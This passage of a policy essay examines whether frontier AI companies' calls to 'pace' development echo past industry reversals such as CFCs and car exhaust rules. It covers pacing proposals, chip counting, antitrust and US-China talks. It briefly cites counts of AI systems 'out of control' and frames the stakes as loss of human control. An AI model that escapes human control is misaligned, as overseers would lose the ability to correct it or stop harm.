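Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman said the limits could rise as people grew more confident in safety measures and as human abilities improved. Each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before it crossed the next threshold. The proposal limits capability rather than speed, though waiting for proof at each threshold could greatly slow a company. Altman and Brockman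 also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them saying that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

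| Measure | Who has accepted it | Limits speed? | Provides for checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | No | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| Delay of the next model | Anthropic | Yes, by at least six weeks | No |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | Yes, slightly | No |
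| Amodei's proposed law | Not enacted | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not agreed | Indirectly, by limiting capability | Yes, proof of safeguards |

All the joint agreements provide for checks, but none limits speed. The only speed limits in force are those Anthropic set for itself. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

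### How much of a reversal this is

The four questions used for the earlier cases have different answers for each leader, because the leaders did not all make the same claim.

| Leader | Earlier position | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable (January 2026) | Asks for legal limits on speed, still calls a pause infeasible | Partial reversal |
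| Altman | Developers could agree on a yearly limit; stopping might not work (2023) | Asks for shared limits on capability | No reversal |
| Hassabis | Would support a pause if everyone else paused (January 2026) | Supports a global pact on human control | No reversal |
| Musk | Signed the pause letter, then called a pause unrealistic (2023) | Agreed with Amodei's call | Too little to judge |

So the industry as a whole did not reverse itself. Altman and Hassabis had long said that a joint slowdown was conceivable, and they became more insistent in 2026. Musk came close to calling restraint impossible in 2023, but he agreed only to a general direction in September, and it is unclear which limits he would accept.

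Amodei still opposes stopping AI development. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But according to VandeHei and Allen, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

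His position on slowing down has arguably changed little apart from the wording. In January he had already accepted slowing down slightly, with a legal framework for companies in democracies. He still wants to keep advanced chips from China, and the lead he hoped this would provide could allow for a wait of two or three months between models.

But he has reversed his position on substantial slowing, even if the one rule he has put a number on is fairly modest. In January he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. By September he hoped to gain an extra year or two, which on that estimate could double the time remaining. He had also said that slowing companies in democracies "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree" would leave authoritarian countries free to carry on, but he now proposes both methods for those companies. In November he asked for a government power to block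 training, which could bring much longer delays than the waiting period.

He accepted this restraint before any law required it. Nobody knows yet whether it will hold or what disadvantages it will bring. The delayed model was not due to start training until January, the 14-day wait is new, and Congress has not passed the proposed law, so his January claim is still untested. His original view may prove right if governments fail to agree or rivals abroad use the delay to catch up.

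DuPont was in a similar position in September 1986, when it accepted a ceiling on CFC emissions but would not agree to end them. It dropped that objection within eighteen months. General Motors also accepted part of what it had called impossible when it put the converter on its 1975 cars. It then joined the other carmakers in asking for a five-year freeze on stricter requirements.

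## Whether the conditions for agreement exist in frontier AI

Nobody can yet tell whether the AI companies will accept stricter limits, as DuPont did, or resist them, as General Motors did, but the seven conditions from the earlier cases give some idea. The table lists the American companies separately from the two leading governments because Congress can bind the companies, but no higher authority can bind the United States or China.

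| Condition | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute in hand | Partly, since they could go on selling current models | No, for military uses |
| Leader expects to gain | Plausibly | Unclear |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, at the frontier |
| Threat of a binding law | Growing | None |
| Visible shock | Many incidents, no disaster | One reported near miss |
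| Workable checks | Proposed, barely tried | Not demonstrated |
| Penalty for staying out | A law would cover everyone | Chip controls, but slowing down would not lift them |

### Few developers, scarce chips

About a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train models at or near the frontier, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of their chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC's most precise machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that is pessimistic about restraint overall, treats this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage. The ozone negotiators used a similar bottleneck when they limited production at a few factories. But chips keep working for years, so a limit on new ones would not affect those already in data centres.

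AI accidents have also become more visible. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, cites a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. It also cites a British group's count of 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026, 306 of them in July. Such counts rise partly because more people use AI and report what goes wrong. None of these incidents has been as great a shock as the ozone hole, but most of the earlier reversals happened without a shock on that scale.

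The threat of a binding law was the best predictor of a reversal, and that threat has grown for frontier AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects both Congress and the White House to be willing to constrain AI progress very soon, with or without a deal with China. He thinks that if politicians have no well-designed limit ready, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new model releases.

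A company that believes Leicht has the same reason DuPont had in 1986 to help write a law early. But Trump answered the September call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). As long as the president opposes a limit, the threat to AI companies is weaker than the one DuPont faced.

### What the AI companies lack

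DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for CFCs to people who needed refrigerators. An AI company has no safer product that it could expect to earn as much from as it hopes to earn from a more capable model. But under pacing it could keep selling the models it already has. If it did less research, it would have more chips free to serve customers, and under a common rule its rivals could not use the time to overtake it. In this respect pacing is closer to the exhaust rules than to the end of CFCs. Investors who put in money on the strength of future models would still lose something.

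Military value is a more serious difference, since no government had to weigh its security when deciding whether to restrict refrigerants. 虎嗅网 retells a CNN report that in the spring an analyst at an American special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment. If CNN's report is accurate, armed forces already rely on these systems enough to act on their mistakes.

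Other developers are also close behind. The best models with openly published weights are Chinese and lag the frontier by some months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the leaders were six months ahead and halved their speed while the others kept theirs, the others would catch up in a year.

That arithmetic holds only if the followers do not depend on the leaders, and American officials say they do. In September the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and adds that Chinese companies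 would also have worse algorithms and models to steal. Such dependence would weaken the claim that rivals would carry on regardless, though the followers could still catch up with whatever the leaders had already built.

Finally, there is little time. Twenty-two years passed between the first paper on CFCs and ozone and the end of CFC production in rich countries. Leicht points out that passing a bill can now take longer than a generation of models, and that in 2027 a regulator who reads quarterly reports could miss a great deal between reports.

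### What a limit would contain

Leicht complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack plans that no one has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. He distinguishes three kinds of limit:

- **Input limits** reduce what companies put into AI development, above all computing power.
- **Safety gates** stop a company from going further until it has met a safety standard.
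- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given time.

OpenAI's November proposal is a set of safety gates, and the waiting period Amodei wants is a speed limit. Input limits, a third option, are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks they are also fairly easy to game. He thinks a lasting system would use all three in sequence, but that practical constraints make most of them almost unworkable today.

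The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has published more detailed plans. In August, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for an American law. They would start with the easiest and then adopt either the second or the third:

1. Companies stop improving frontier models for a while. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
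2. Companies spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. That would leave 5% for everything else.
3. Companies may use a model for AI research only some months after its training ends, perhaps nine.
4. Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity.

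The second option includes a publication rule because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, but could easily see whether a company has published its work. A company that passed off secret improvements as safety research would have to reveal them to its competitors. The authors consider the fourth option the best in principle, but it depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse.

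In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that caps the share of computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

The group has used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time several measures would gain. The table combines figures from Larsen and Dean with those from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

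| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using a new model in research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, from January 2027 | About 1 year |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the two waits delay the point at which AI can do all AI research by itself, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities, and the cap delays what Larsen and Dean call the intelligence explosion. Lifland warns that the uncertainty is wide and thinks the first figure is slightly too low. But the order makes sense, because a company that postpones one training run can keep doing research in the meantime, while a cap restricts the research itself.

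Lifland also thinks the world needs many years of delay, not one or two, before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research at once, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing. Amodei hopes a year or two would be enough. If so, American law could provide most of the delay, whereas on Lifland's view it could only give governments time to negotiate.

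### Counting chips and watching what they do

To check compliance with a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to find out how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for.

Counting AI chips resembles the bookkeeping of chemical weapons inspectors. A few factories make the chips, so an inspector could compare the number made with the number buyers report and ask about any that are missing.

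Finding the large data centres should be easier than finding a germ laboratory. Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of hard limits, gives the example of a ceiling of 10²⁷ calculations for training one model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. Reaching the ceiling in three months would take about 320,000 of these chips, and running and cooling them would use some 450 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. A site like that is visible in satellite images, and the electricity company can detect it from its power use.

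In the same example, if better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years about 36,000 chips could do the same job in the same time. The ceiling would have to keep falling to stay effective, and the sites would become easier to hide. The essay's counting rules leave another gap because the final model's total excludes training runs that developers try and then discard. Much of AI research consists of such trials, which Larsen and Dean's cap would include.

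The hardest thing to establish is how the chips are being used. Like the tanks that can grow either vaccines or biological weapons, the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look much the same from outside. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. The company would convert its use of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

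Small errors matter more under a tight cap. Suppose a company owns a million chips and may use 15% of them, or 150,000, to improve its models. If it conceals another 50,000, it has hidden only 5% of its chips but can do a third more research than the rule allows. Mislabelling jobs could have the same effect, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of work that improves capabilities. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail.

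The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a first step toward on-site inspection, and the chemical weapons treaty shows that inspectors can enter a plant without giving away its secrets. But no two rival governments have tried to check each other's AI development. Inspectors have not yet shown that they could spot a training run that a data centre's owner had deliberately mislabelled, or find unrecorded chips that had been smuggled. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company can rent one in another country over the internet.

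### Competitors who agree to slow down

American law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products is close to a textbook example of one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

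On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their argument that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks weak on that evidence, because the subscribers must show that the companies agreed, not merely that their leaders said similar things. None of the leaders had promised a particular pace, which protects the companies in court but also means the statements do little to slow anyone down. A pact with dates and numbers would restrain the companies far better, but it would also give the next plaintiff a much stronger case.

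Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, collects answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government intends to prosecute, but customers could still sue them for triple damages. Congress could prevent those suits by passing an exemption.

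An exemption is risky because companies that may legally discuss how fast to improve their products could end up discussing prices, or how to delay controls, as the Justice Department said the carmakers had done.

A law that set the limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. They may also lobby for that law together, since the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors do not break the antitrust laws by jointly asking the government for legislation, even if it would hurt their rivals. Similarly, from 1987 the CFC makers shared the cost of testing substitutes for toxicity, while governments decided how much CFC anyone could make. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private pact but only a small one to the legislation that Amodei now wants. A company that would rather not slow down can also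 use antitrust law as a respectable excuse for waiting.

### Beijing's reply

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate while also urging Washington to hold it back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

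China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the essay was full of "containment provisions". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said the obvious question from Beijing's side was, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

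The Montreal Protocol's trade bans also put pressure on countries, but a country could escape them by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits. The chip controls that Amodei wants would continue whether or not China slowed down, so they give it no reason to slow down. Following the Protocol's example, Washington could instead offer chips in return for inspections and a limit, which neither government has proposed. That would make the controls less useful for keeping America ahead, which is what Amodei values them for. According to 虎嗅网, the American trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks.

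Chinese officials have not called restraint impossible. The head of the Ministry of State Security wrote in favour of speeding up a system to manage AI's risks, and Xi Jinping called for shared rules in July. These statements could be sincere, or they could be an easy way for China, which is behind, to ask the leading country to slow down.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. In November it was still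 unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Neither the US nor China agreed to limit anything. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump opposed global regulation. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

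A channel like this can precede limits without causing them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963. Within two months they had also agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, because other countries could detect those tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and did not limit long-range missiles until 1972, when each side could count the other's from satellites. If AI follows the same pattern, the first limits will cover whatever each government can check without the other's help, perhaps the number of very large data centres.

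### Who gains from a limit

David Sacks criticized the November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A leading AI company could do this by asking for audits and tests that it can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar accusation against Amodei in September, for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the rules Amodei wants leave the industry to police itself, not that they are too strict. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and about to go public. Amodei wanted other companies to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already had.

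Karpf was particularly scornful of the embedded evaluators. He argued that bank examiners can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits among much better-paid engineers at Anthropic, he said, will eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company, which answers part of this objection but does not settle who would pay the evaluators or how much.

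It is unclear whether Anthropic would gain from Amodei's plan. An equal limit on everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, but a waiting period would most hurt the company with the newest model and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This suggests that investors did not expect it to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

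DuPont expected to gain from a limit on CFCs, and the treaty still worked, so a company's profit from a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Cigarette makers also gained when Congress banned their broadcast advertisements, but smoking then began to rise again. The difference is that DuPont's profit depended on the limit working, because it could make money from substitutes only if customers stopped buying CFCs. The cigarette companies saved money on advertising whether or not anyone smoked less.

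An AI company under a speed limit is in some ways closer to the cigarette makers. It would go on selling the same kind of product, and a weak limit that reassured the public might suit it better than a strict one. The ozone treaty had other protections that AI rules could copy. Governments set the limits and tightened them several times, and Congress taxed the windfall profits. Amodei's proposal does let an agency substantially lengthen the waiting period. A good test of the charge of regulatory capture would be whether Anthropic still supported the law after an agency used that power against it.

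### Two conclusions from the same history

Some people conclude from cases like CFCs and vinyl chloride that industries often call restraint impossible when it isn't, so AI companies' claims that it is impossible deserve little weight. This holds only if AI companies have the same motive to exaggerate as the PVC makers had, and if the restraint is also a common rule that one government can enforce. The motive does look similar, since a company that calls a slowdown impossible can carry on with a clear conscience.

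Discounting companies' claim that a restraint is impossible does not show that it is possible. Suppose companies would call a restraint impossible 90% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, although the true percentages are unknown. Someone who initially thought possibility and impossibility equally likely should then raise their estimate that the restraint is impossible from 50% to about 53% after hearing the claim. Because the claim would provide almost no information, they would have to look at the technology, the law and the companies' rivals instead.

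Others conclude that AI belongs with bombing, autonomous weapons and the Kyoto Protocol, where the pessimists have mostly been right so far. This is true only if the reason restraint failed in those cases is also present in AI and will last. Powerful governments refused to give up bombers because bombers worked, and the United States expected to lose from Kyoto even if everyone else complied.

Each conclusion applies to a different kind of limit. An American limit on American companies would resemble the exhaust rules, because it would involve few firms and one legislature, and the firms could keep selling their product. A limit that also bound China would have to overcome most of the obstacles that defeated the ban on bombing, including the lack of any authority that could punish violations. Amodei's January claim covered both kinds of limit, and evidence that an American limit is possible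 does not show that one including China is possible too.

Even between governments, AI differs from bombing because a country that lost control of its own AI would be among the first victims. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that loss of control was likely, each would gain from holding back even if the other did not, just as the EPA calculated that the United States would gain from limiting CFCs even if other countries did not. If they think the winner of the race will be safe, each has reason to race. In November Xi was talking about keeping AI under human control and Bessent about "keeping human judgment firmly in command", but neither government had slowed anything down for that reason.
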